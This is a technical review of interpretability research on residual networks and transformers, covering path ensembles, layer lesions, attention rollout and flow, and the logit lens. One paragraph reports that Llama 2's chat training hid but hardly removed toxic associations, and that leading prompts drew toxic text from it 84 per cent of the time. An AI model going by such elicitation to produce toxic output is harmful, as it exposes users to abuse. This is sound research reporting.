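*Wider or Deeper* (Wu, Shen and van den Hengel, 2016) argues the second point. Block 2 receives the sum x₀ + F₁(x₀), and a nonlinear function of a sum is not generally the sum of the function's values. Suppose F₂ is a ReLU, x₀ is 3 and F₁(x₀) is −2. Then F₂(3 − 2) is 1, while F₂(3) + F₂(−2) is 3. The output of 1 therefore can't be divided between the path that enters only block 2 and the path that enters both blocks. Without such divisions, a network of n blocks is a sum of n + 1 terms, so the number of sub-networks grows linearly with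 depth rather than exponentially.

Deleting a block leaves half of the routes in the diagram intact, but it changes the input to every later block, so the surviving routes no longer carry what they carried before. Greff and colleagues asked how a block can still work under these conditions, which the ensemble interpretation does not explain. On their account, neighbouring blocks refine the same features, so a block still receives roughly the input it was trained on when a neighbour is missing.

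In *Wider or Deeper*, Wu and colleagues rejected the exponential ensemble interpretation but accepted the gradient measurements and the importance of short paths. They argued that if gradients fade after about 17 blocks, a much deeper network never trains its early and late blocks fully together, and the extra parameters would be more useful in wider layers. Their best network had 17 residual blocks and outperformed the 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

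Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, drew a more favourable conclusion from a similar design. They put several functions side by side in each block and added all their outputs to the state. With about 1.7 million parameters each, a 14-layer network with ten functions per block had 6.42 per cent error on CIFAR-10, close to the 6.37 per cent of a 110-layer ResNet. They took this as support for the ensemble view, but another of their results counts against that view. By their own count, a network with m functions in total has 2ᵐ paths. Their 8-layer network had 69 functions, compared with 60 in the 14-layer network and 54 in the ResNet, so it had by far the most paths, yet it also had the highest error, 7.37 per cent. Some sequential depth evidently helps more than additional paths.

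*The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) analyses ResNets as dynamic ensembles. Wu and colleagues summarize its result as an ensemble whose depth grows during training. The change takes place mostly in the scaling factor of batch normalization. This would explain why very deep ResNets are easy to train at the start and still benefit from depth later.

### Path expansions for nonlinear networks

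Newer work recovers something like the 2ⁿ terms with Taylor series. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply every block's output by a number λ and expand the network in powers of λ:

xₙ = x₀ + λ ∑ Fᵢ(x₀) + λ² ∑ F′ⱼ(x₀)Fᵢ(x₀) + terms in λ³ and higher.

The sum after λ² runs over all pairs in which block i comes before block j, and F′ⱼ is the matrix of derivatives of Fⱼ. There are n terms in λ and n(n − 1)/2 in λ², which match the numbers of paths of length one and two. But the term F′ⱼ(x₀)Fᵢ(x₀) measures how much the output of block i changes block j's output on the original input. It is not the composition Fⱼ(Fᵢ(x₀)) that the diagram of paths suggests.

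Dherin and Munn present this as a proof of the ensemble view, but grant that the analogy is inexact because the paths share parameters. The proof is also most informative when λ is small, and in an ordinary ResNet λ is 1. Because the number of terms explodes with depth, the output can explode too, which would explain why deep residual networks have needed normalization. With λ = 1/n, Dherin and Munn could train networks thousands of layers deep without normalization. Accuracy fell somewhat, but λ = 1/√n recovered much or all of the lost accuracy.

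The expansion suggests a simpler explanation for the lesion results than voting. If each block changes the state only a little, deleting block i removes one small term, λFᵢ(x₀), and some even smaller ones. Swapping two neighbouring blocks changes only terms of order λ² and higher. Running a group of blocks in parallel on the same input drops only the interactions within the group, which are also of order λ² and higher. A network with small updates should therefore tolerate all of these changes, and should tolerate swaps better than deletions.

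In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) use jets to obtain paths that can be evaluated separately. A jet is a truncated Taylor series treated as a function of its expansion point. Where a block receives a sum a + b, they replace its output with a weighted combination of an expansion around a and an expansion around b, plus a remainder for the approximation error. Repeating this step through the network yields 2ⁿ functions from input to output and an accumulated remainder.

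In a linear network the remainder disappears and the jets reproduce the eight terms of the table. A transformer without feed-forward layers also expands exactly if its attention patterns are held fixed, as Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021. In general, the remainder need not shrink, even with more terms in the Taylor series, and different choices of weights give different expansions. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the method as a way to rewrite a network rather than approximate it. The remainder is part of the expansion, and its size has to be measured experimentally.

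Individual paths can still be useful. A path that skips every attention layer depends only on the current token, so one can evaluate it on the whole vocabulary and list the word pairs it favours, without any test text. Chen and colleagues did this for Llama 2 7B before and after the training that turned it into a chat assistant. The model's score on a standard toxicity benchmark fell from 21.25 to 0, but the probability that the paths gave to toxic word pairs hardly changed, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. This agrees with a separate test in which strongly leading prompts drew toxic text from the chat model 84 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the original.

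### Lesion studies of language models

Does the 2016 result hold for transformers? *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), which Veit co-wrote, took single blocks out of trained vision transformers. Removing attention layers did more harm than removing the same number of feed-forward layers. For language models, an appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a direct repeat of the deletion experiment. Only the very first layer was crucial, and each of the other deletions raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. ("Layer" in these studies usually means a whole block.)

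Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn and swapped each neighbouring pair in GPT-2 models with up to 48 layers and Pythia models with up to 32, testing the results on a million tokens. The altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original accuracy without retraining, but any change to the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping did less damage than deleting, as one would expect if the updates are small. Lad and colleagues cite the 2016 work and suspect that residual connections let training form ensembles of shallow sub-networks in transformers too.

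Larger rearrangements have a clearer cost. Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, altered long stretches of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers:

| Change to the model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
| Layers 15 to 25 in random order | 9.1 |
| Layers 17 to 27 all in parallel | 9.3 |
| Layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs | 9.1 |

Calvo González and colleagues regard these increases as small. A perplexity of 6.2 corresponds to a typical probability of 16 per cent for the correct next token, and 9.1 corresponds to 11 per cent, so the model is clearly worse but far from broken. The interactions lost when layers run in parallel must therefore be useful but not essential. Deleting layers raised perplexity sooner than shuffling them did. When fewer pairs of layers ran in parallel, the model generated text about 1.2 times as fast and kept 95 to 99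 per cent of its accuracy.

A model can tolerate a missing layer without its layers being copies of one another. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged the layers of Llama 2 7B and BERT in several ways. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did the most damage, much more than removing them. Running them in random order did comparatively little damage, and reversing them did somewhat more. The middle layers seem to share a representation but do different things with it.

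How robust a model looks also depends on the test. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares two tests, replacing one layer with a copy of another and exchanging the two layers. In GPT-2 Medium, copying changed the predictions only slightly for 98 of the 276 possible pairs. In Qwen3-8B, the two tests led to different choices of layers to remove, and perplexity rose several times less when the exchange test was used. In Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of test made no difference. Garcia also found that the gap between the tests grows during training, so it is not simply a property of the architecture.

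The choice of task matters even more. When Sun and colleagues ran the middle layers in parallel and averaged their outputs, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. In one example, the altered model set up the right calculation but computed 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing even one layer can sharply reduce scores on GSM8K and on a programming benchmark, and that the sensitive layers vary with the model and the task. Solving a maths problem takes many tokens, and an early wrong digit can make the rest of the solution wrong, whereas a classifier answers only once.

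A layer that is expendable on average can still matter for the current token. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B has little effect on what later layers compute or on predictions for future tokens, but can change the current prediction considerably. The layers in the second half seem to make mostly independent corrections to the same output. Of all the findings on language models, this is perhaps the closest to the view of a residual network as an ensemble whose members vote.

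The 2016 result thus holds in language models for average next-token prediction, with the first layer as a consistent exception, but not for tasks that need many correct steps in a row. The comparison also lacks a counterpart to VGG, which had no residual connections. Sun and colleagues suggest running the same tests on transformers trained without them. Until someone does, it is unclear how much of the language models' robustness to lesions comes from residual connections.

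### Averaging over layers

A more modest version of the ensemble idea treats the n layers as the members, rather than the 2ⁿ paths. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that extra layers help a language model mainly by averaging out the errors in many noisy estimates. The squared error of an average of n independent estimates falls as 1/n. In a fit to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla family of models, the part of the loss that depends on depth fell as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3.

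This alone would not rule out the rival explanation that the layers approximate one smooth process in ever finer steps. Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks to imitate deeper ones. When the deep network followed a smooth process, the exponent approached −3 by the end of training, and when its layers were unrelated, the exponent stayed near −1. In Pythia models, successive updates to the state also point in nearly unrelated directions, which fits averaging better than a smooth path. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some other mechanism could produce the same pattern.

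Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, constructed a simplified attention model in which the averaging is exact. Each of its L layers reads the same fixed context and adds 1/L of its own estimate to the output. Let A be the mean squared error of a single layer and C the mean product of the errors of two different layers. The squared error of the whole model is then

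C + (A − C)/L.

Adding layers reduces the errors on which the layers differ, but the loss cannot fall below a floor set by C, the error they have in common. On a task that required averaging the labels of the two most relevant tokens, the loss above this floor fell roughly as 1/L. Peng and colleagues obtain a true ensemble here because no layer changes what another layer reads from the context. Such changes are what make the general case hard.

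In a full language model, layers do build on one another, at least in groups. Liu and colleagues gave Pythia 12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the embeddings of the landmark's name, and restored one intermediate state at a time to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle". Of the two groups of layers that stood out, the earlier appears to retrieve what the model has stored about the Space Needle, and the later appears to extract the city. The layers within each group may well be averaging, but the later group depends on the output of the earlier one.

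## Tracing attention across layers

The paths in a residual network lead from layer to layer. In a transformer, they also lead from token to token through attention. In the first layer, the attention patterns show which tokens each position draws on, because each vector still represents one token. By the second layer, the vector at each position is already a mixture. If a head in layer 6 puts 80 per cent of its weight on the word "keys", it draws on whatever has accumulated at that position, which may include much of the rest of the sentence, so its pattern doesn't show which input words mattered.

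In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT-base, a 12-layer model in which each token can attend to the text on both sides. For every vector inside the model, they computed the gradient with respect to each input token and expressed its size as a share of the total. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after layer 6 and 10.7 per cent after the last layer. The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7 per cent is still about six times an equal share. Although the final vectors depended mostly on context, Brunner and colleagues could still identify the original token from 93 per cent of them, using a learned linear map and a search for the nearest input token in the same sentence.

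### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already debating whether attention weights explain predictions in simpler models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and its gradient averaged only 0.37, and they could often find very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set weights to zero in trained text classifiers. Removing the item with the highest weight usually left the decision unchanged, and removing items in order of gradient often changed it sooner than removing them in order of weight. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters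 that compute them, and that an explanation can be valid without being the only one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides argued mainly from experiments.

Jain and Wallace also trained models that processed each word separately before the attention layer. In these models, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Much of the disagreement between the two therefore seems to come from mixing information across words before the attention layer. In a transformer, all the earlier attention layers contribute to this mixing.

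### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both begin by averaging the attention patterns of all heads in a layer. Call the average W, and let V be the matrix whose rows are the vectors at each position. With the residual connection, the new vectors are

V + WV = (W + I)V,

where I is the identity matrix. The rows of W add up to one, so those of W + I add up to two. Dividing by two gives

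A = ½W + ½I.

In each layer's matrix A, the entry in row i and column j is the share of position i's new vector that comes from position j's old one. For a model with L layers, attention rollout is the product A_L … A₂A₁. Each entry of this product is found by multiplying the shares along every route from an input token to a final position, then adding the results.

Here is a calculation for three tokens and two layers in a GPT-style model, where no token can attend to a later one. Each row lists one token's attention weights on tokens 1, 2 and 3.

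| Reading token | Layer 1: W₁ | Layer 1: A₁ | Layer 2: W₂ | Layer 2: A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Token 2 | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.75, 0) |
| Token 3 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0.4, 0.6) |

The last row of A₂ says how to combine the rows of A₁ for token 3:

0 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.4 × (0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.6 × (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) = (0.22, 0.30, 0.48).

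In layer 2, token 3 gives no weight to token 1, but rollout still assigns token 1 a share of 0.22. Of this, 0.16 comes through token 2, which attended heavily to token 1 in layer 1, and 0.06 comes from token 3's attention in layer 1. The same calculation gives (0.55, 0.45, 0) for token 2 and (1, 0, 0) for token 1.

Multiplying out the product shows what rollout assumes about paths:

A₂A₁ = ¼(W₂W₁ + W₂ + W₁ + I).

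A residual network with two layers has four paths, which pass through neither layer, only the first, only the second, or both. Each has a weight of one quarter. For single heads, a product like W₂W₁, which represents the path through both layers, is the pattern of what Elhage and colleagues later called a virtual attention head. With 12 layers, all 4,096 paths have equal weight, although nothing in the model guarantees that they contribute equally. In the image networks that Veit and colleagues studied, the gradient came mostly from relatively short paths.

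### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same matrices A but treats their entries as pipe capacities. To score an input token, it computes the most that can flow to that token from a chosen position in the top layer without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the shares along the route.

In the example, token 3 can send 0.4 to token 1 through token 2, where both pipes have a capacity of 0.4, and another 0.1 through its own position, where the pipes have capacities of 0.6 and 0.1. The attention flow to token 1 is therefore 0.5. For tokens 2 and 3 it is 0.5 and 0.6. These scores don't add up to one because each token gets its own calculation, with all the pipes empty at the start. They are also closer together than the rollout shares of 0.22, 0.30 and 0.48. This is in line with Abnar and Zuidema's observation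 that, in real models, attention flow spreads weight over a set of important tokens while rollout is more focused.

With only two layers, one can find the maximum flow by adding up the routes. In deeper models, routes share pipes, so the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm. For a model with d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the cost as proportional to d × n² for rollout and d² × n⁴ for attention flow. Doubling the length of the text then makes rollout four times as expensive and attention flow 16 times. (The figure for rollout holds when one traces a single final position. Multiplying the full matrices in the ordinary way takes time proportional to d × n³.)

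### Agreement with other measures

In the main test, a model was given the beginning of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and had to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Abnar and Zuidema trained a transformer with six layers, eight heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. It used GPT-2's blocks but let tokens attend in both directions, and it made its prediction from a special token added to the input. Its accuracy was 96 per cent.

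They compared the attention scores for this special token with two other measures of importance. One, called blank-out, replaces one input word at a time with an "unknown" token and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The other is the gradient with respect to each input token. The table gives average rank correlations over 2,000 test sentences, with attention traced back from different layers.

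| Method | Blank-out: layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Gradient: layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In the upper layers, both methods agree with the other measures much better than the attention weights alone do. But on this task, the raw weights of the first layer, where the tokens have not yet mixed, do almost as well as a rollout through all six layers (0.69 against 0.71 for blank-out, and 0.53 against 0.54 for gradients).

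The gains were also much smaller in a model that someone else had trained, a compressed version of BERT that classified the sentiment of film reviews. Over 100 examples, the final layer's attention weights had a correlation of 0.09 with the gradients, compared with 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow. Abnar and Zuidema also asked BERT to fill in a missing "his" or "her" in two sentences. Attention flow pointed to the person who matched the model's choice in both sentences, and rollout did so in one.

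None of these models was a decoder like GPT, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and attention flow favour early tokens in decoders. In the three-token model, if every token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, token 3's rollout would be about (0.32, 0.24, 0.44), with more on token 1 than on token 2. This happens because token 1 can attend only to itself, so whatever reaches it stays there, and its share approaches one as the number of layers grows. They recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

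### What rollout leaves out

In a real transformer, attention adds this to the vector at position i:

the sum over heads h and positions j of αʰᵢⱼ × fʰ(xⱼ).

Here αʰᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and fʰ multiplies a vector by the head's value matrix and then its output matrix. Rollout leaves out fʰ, so it treats each head as copying whole vectors from one position to another. In the verb-number model, a head can write to at most 16 of the stream's 128 dimensions.

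Averaging the heads loses more information. Multiplying the averaged patterns of two layers gives the average of the products over all pairs of heads, or 64 pairs if each layer has eight heads. Every pair counts equally, whether or not the later head reads from the subspace the earlier one wrote to. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity, and their appendix describes how to analyse them separately.

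Rollout also ignores the feed-forward layers, which can amplify one token's contribution to a vector and cancel another's. Attention weights are never negative, so rollout cannot show that a word counted against the model's prediction. Finally, it sets the residual connection's share to one half without measuring it.

Rollout thus sums over paths, as a residual network does, but leaves out the vectors that travel along them. Several researchers worked on including these vectors, some of them before rollout appeared.

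### Weights without a unique meaning

Brunner and colleagues proved that a head's output often does not determine its attention weights. For example, in a head whose values are single numbers, three tokens might have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) both give an average of 2, so the rest of the model receives the same result from either.

A head's transformed vectors span at most as many dimensions as the head has, which is 64 in BERT-base. With 128 tokens, a row of attention weights can therefore change in at least 64 independent directions without changing the head's output. Requiring the weights to add up to one removes at most one of these directions. Softmax weights are all greater than zero, so a small enough change in any remaining direction still leaves a valid set of weights.

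The proof shares a weakness with the experiments of Jain and Wallace. Other attention weights would give the same head output, but the model's queries and keys produce only one set. The proof does establish that part of a long attention pattern can have no effect. Brunner and colleagues remove this part and call the rest effective attention. Effective attention is the same as ordinary attention in texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the two diverge as texts get longer. The middle layers of BERT give large weights to the separator token that marks the end of each passage, but this peak disappears in effective attention. Abnar and Zuidema suggested using effective attention in their own methods, although its entries can be negative, so it no longer divides the input into shares.

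### The length of what a head adds

A more direct remedy is to measure f. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) replaced the weight α with the length of αf(x), the vector that one token contributes to a head's output. A large weight on a very short f(x) then gives a small value.

In BERT-base, the separator token's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector have a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that attend to it strongly take almost nothing from it. An earlier study had proposed that heads attend to the separator when they have nothing useful to add, and the vector lengths support this. Common words also tend to have shorter vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's rank and the length of its vector, but only 0.06 between its rank and its attention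 weight. BERT's value and output matrices reduce the contribution of common words, which an attention pattern doesn't show.

They also used attention in a German-to-English translation model to guess which source word corresponds to each translated word, and compared the guesses with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with attention weights and 25.0 per cent with vector lengths. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 per cent. This comparison is better evidence than a correlation with gradients, because the gradient of αf(x) with respect to f(x) is α, which, like the attention weight, does not depend on the length of the vector.

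### How much the residual connection carries

In September 2021, three months before the framework paper, the same group extended the method to the whole attention block. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) shows that a block's output can be written as an exact sum of vectors, one for each input position. The residual connection is already an addition, and layer normalization can also be split into one term per position if its standard deviation is held fixed.

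They then divided the output into what came from other positions and what came from the position itself, through either its residual connection or its attention to itself. The mixing ratio is the length of the first vector divided by the sum of both lengths. For BERT-base on passages from Wikipedia, the average depends greatly on what one includes:

| What the calculation includes | Average mixing ratio |
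|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Lengths of the attention vectors | 85.2% |
| Attention weights with rollout's fixed half for the residual connection | 48.6% |
| Lengths, with the actual residual vector | 22.3% |
| Lengths, residual vector and layer normalization | 18.8% |

Rollout therefore overstates the mixing in BERT-base by a factor of about two and a half. The error compounds with depth. If every one of 12 layers kept 51.4 per cent at its own position, about 0.03 per cent would remain there throughout. At 81.2 per cent per layer, the figure is about 8 per cent. (Vector lengths don't multiply exactly in this way, so this only gives a sense of scale.)

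No single constant could replace the half accurately, because the ratio for individual tokens ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent. It was higher in early layers than in late ones, and higher in small models, averaging 37 per cent in the smallest BERT and 15 per cent in BERT-large. In the middle and later layers, it was also higher for masked words, which the model has to infer from context. Kobayashi and colleagues tested only masked language models. Most words in BERT's input are not masked, and for those the correct output is the word itself. A GPT-style model must turn each token's vector into a prediction of the next token, so it may well mix more.

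An average mixing ratio of 19 per cent seems to contradict Brunner and colleagues' finding that a token's own share falls to 31 per cent after one layer. Part of the difference comes from how the two methods combine contributions from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues add the sizes of the gradients, so contributions never cancel, while Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors first and then measure the result. For 57 perpendicular vectors of equal length, the first method gives a total about 7.5 times as large as the second. The gradients also pass through the feed-forward layer, which the mixing ratio leaves out. A residual stream can thus receive many small contributions from its context and still point mostly in its original direction.

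### Influence patterns

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, followed gradients along individual paths, which includes everything that rollout omits. The influence of a path is the product of the derivatives along it, averaged over inputs on a straight line from a row of mask tokens to the actual sentence. As in a residual network, the influences of all paths add up exactly to the full gradient.

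A sentence of ten words has at least 10¹¹ paths, so Lu and colleagues search greedily. For each input word, they go layer by layer and choose the position that carries the most influence. Then, for each step between layers, they choose either one attention head or the residual connection. The search may miss the best path, and it keeps only one path when several may matter.

On tests of grammar and sentiment, residual connections made up 75.4 per cent of the chosen steps. A random choice among eight heads and one residual connection would give about 11 per cent. In sentences where another noun stood between the subject and its verb, the subject's influence typically stayed at its own position through most of the layers, then moved to the verb through one head in the last layer. This fits the later description of the residual stream as a memory that holds information until some layer reads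 it. The intervening noun had a negative influence on the correct verb form. Patterns based on attention weights could not distinguish this from a positive influence.

To test the patterns, Lu and colleagues set every intermediate vector outside them to zero. On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, the reduced model was right 96 to 100 per cent of the time, about as often as the full model. Patterns that followed the largest attention weights gave 49 to 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the method, because the search looked for paths that favour the correct answer. On one test of reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the reduced model scored 99 per cent and the full model only 73, so the patterns cannot be a neutral summary of the full model's behaviour. Replacing the residual connections in the more detailed patterns with all the attention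 heads of the same layer reduced accuracy to roughly chance, which is stronger evidence that the heads can't substitute for the residual connections.

### Rollout in 2026

Researchers still use rollout but make more modest claims for it. In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) studied transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood measurements and similar variables, each with its own token. They measured how much the rows of the rollout matrix differ, using a coefficient that is 1 when two rows have nothing in common and 0 when all rows are the same. The coefficient was 0.17 with three layers and 0.0000015 with 20, although the models predicted age about equally well at every depth. In the deepest model, rollout therefore gives practically the same list of sources for every position.

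Most of this convergence probably comes from rollout's assumption about the residual connection. If attention is spread evenly, each layer multiplies the differences between rows by the weight on the identity matrix, which rollout sets to one half. The coefficient would then be ½ᴸ after L layers, and Biccari and colleagues measured between one and two times that value at every depth they tried. With a residual share of 81 per cent, as in BERT-base, and evenly spread attention, the coefficient would still be about 0.015 after 20 layers.

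The common list of sources reflects training, since it was much further from uniform in trained models than in random ones. But its ranking of all 72 variables barely correlated with a gradient-based measure of their effect on the prediction, although the two shared at least half of their top six variables on average. Biccari and colleagues therefore use rollout to describe how attention spreads through a model, not to explain its output.

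Rollout gives mixed results as an explanation of image classifiers. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested it on a vision transformer that recognizes defects in maps of silicon wafers. They blanked out pixels in rollout's order of importance and tracked the model's confidence in its original answer. The confidence averaged 0.21 throughout the process, where lower is better. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, scored 0.43 to 0.53 on three other networks. But RISE, which tries thousands of random masks and needs no access to the model's internals, scored 0.09 on the same vision transformer.

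Rollout's advantage over Grad-CAM also depended on the test. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of blanking them, rollout's score rose to 0.69, and a convolutional network with Grad-CAM did best. On photographs of manufactured objects, rollout had the worst score of the four pairings, 0.77, but its maps overlapped best with the defects that people had marked. A map can evidently highlight the right part of an image without showing what the model relied on. Rollout's practical advantage is speed, since it needs only one pass through the model, while RISE used 4,000.

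## The logit lens

Attention rollout and related methods trace where the information in a vector came from, but they don't show what the model would predict from that vector. The post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) showed this by applying the model's last step, which turns the final vector into logits, to the vectors in the middle. The author named the method the logit lens and shared it on LessWrong, a web forum with many readers in AI safety, as an observation from working with OpenAI's GPT-2.

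### Stopping the model early

The largest GPT-2 has 48 blocks and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. Let x be a token's state after any of these blocks, and let U be the unembedding matrix. The logit lens computes

logits = U · norm(x),

where norm is the model's final layer normalization. After block 48, these are the model's actual logits. After an earlier block, they are the logits the model would produce if the remaining blocks added nothing to the stream. A reading after block 20 is therefore the output of a GPT-2 that has lost its last 28 blocks. Language models tolerate the loss of one block well, but this is a far bigger lesion, so it isn't obvious that the readings should make sense.

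In the two-dimensional example, the state is (1, 0) after the embedding, (1, 2) after layer 1 and (2, 1) after layer 2. The unembedding vectors are (1, −1) for "rain", (1, 1) for "falls" and (0, 2) for "stops". Without normalization, the lens just takes dot products:

| Point of reading | Logits: "rain", "falls", "stops" | Probabilities | KL divergence from the final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
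| Embedding | 1, 1, 0 | 42%, 42%, 16% | 0.40 bits |
| After layer 1 | −1, 3, 4 | 0.5%, 27%, 73% | 0.87 bits |
| After layer 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 9%, 67%, 24% | 0 |

The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how much each earlier reading differs from the final prediction. It is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all words, where p is a word's probability in the final prediction and q is its probability in the earlier reading. The top guess starts as a tie between "rain" and "falls", then changes to "stops", and finally to "falls". The reading after layer 1 is further from the final prediction than the reading of the bare embedding, so the method itself does not force the readings to converge.

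### GPT-2's successive guesses

In GPT-2, they mostly converge. nostalgebraist ran the lens on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and plotted the results as grids, with tokens along one axis and layers along the other.

One set of plots shows the top guess in each cell. After "GPT-3, an", early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the guess "oreceptor" later changed to the correct "oregressive". After "175", the guess changed from "million" to a comma, although the text continued with "billion". Another set shows how each layer ranks the model's final top guess. By the middle layers, that token usually ranked near the top of the 50,257 candidates, though not always first. The KL divergence from the final prediction also fell fairly smoothly from the first block to the last.

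The post describes a typical sequence in which the readings start as nonsense, become words of the right part of speech or register, and then become better guesses, though some stages are sometimes missing. This resembles the iterative refinement that researchers had already proposed for residual networks. In the post, nostalgebraist speculated that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", immediately turning its input into a predicted output and then improving the prediction. nostalgebraist also warned that a state probably contains information that logits can't reveal.

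### The missing input

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and, transposed, to unembed them. The lens can therefore detect input tokens as easily as output tokens, and applying it to a bare embedding gives nearly all the probability to the input token. After the first block, however, the input token was almost never still the most probable. By KL divergence, the state was already closer to the final output, 47 blocks later, than to the input.

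This was a puzzle, because nostalgebraist had a good reason to expect the states to change gradually. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the state unchanged. Weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the weights, favours spreading a change over many layers. If the size of a change is proportional to the weights that produce it, making it all in one layer incurs a penalty of 1, while making a quarter of it in each of four layers incurs a total penalty of 4 × 1/16 = 1/4. Early layers should then look like the input and late layers like the output, with a gradual transition between them.

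GPT-2 also clearly retains its input in some form. Given a text that used the word "plasma" twice in parallel sentences, it correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became its top guess only in the last few layers. The post's author considered whether the model might store a token as a prediction of what usually follows it, but doubted this, partly because some guesses from very early layers, such as "Garland", were not plausible next words.

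Readers' comments resolved part of the puzzle. One pointed out that KL divergence is asymmetric and is not a distance, so a state can be close to both the input and the output. When the lens is applied to a bare embedding, it gives almost no probability to anything but the input token. The ratio p/q in the formula is therefore enormous for most words the model finally predicts, so the first plots exaggerated the initial jump. nostalgebraist then measured the divergence from the input instead and added the results to the post. The jump was still there but far smaller. Input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257, and the first "plasma" stayed strikingly readable. Perhaps early layers preserve rare tokens for later copying, but "G" and "PT" in the passage about GPT-3 were not preserved as well, and three commas in the same passage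 changed quite differently from layer to layer.

Another reader thought the jump was natural because a bare embedding is a guess based on a single token, and the first block brings in hundreds of tokens of context. A third suggested training a linear map to recover the input from each layer, to learn whether the information was gone or just in a form the unembedding couldn't decode. Brunner and colleagues had already done this with BERT and could usually recover the original token. Failing to find information with the lens is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

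### The same method on BERT

A later comment pointed to a paper by Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, which had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier. They applied BERT's own output layer to each of its hidden layers. On film reviews, the top guess at intermediate layers was the input token more than 80 per cent of the time in most of the models they tested, though not in BERT-large. From layers 8 and 9 of one model, they recovered the sentence "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" word for word.

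In both GPT-2 and BERT, the middle layers resemble the output. The two models seem to behave in opposite ways because, for unmasked words, BERT's correct output is the same as its input.

Kao and colleagues concluded that each layer changes the state only a little and tried duplicating layers. A version of ALBERT, a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer, could still reproduce about 80 per cent of its input when they extended it to 50 layers. They doubted that residual connections alone could explain why the states were readable, since BERT-base and BERT-large both have them but differed so much in readability. The logit lens post described its observation as one its author had "not seen made elsewhere", so the two groups apparently reached the same idea separately.

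### More models and a changed decoder

In May 2021, nostalgebraist added a notebook that applied the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including CTRL and the open GPT-Neo family. The notebook also examines the contributions of the attention and feed-forward layers within each block. Around the same time, Geva and colleagues were using layer-by-layer readings to study feed-forward layers.

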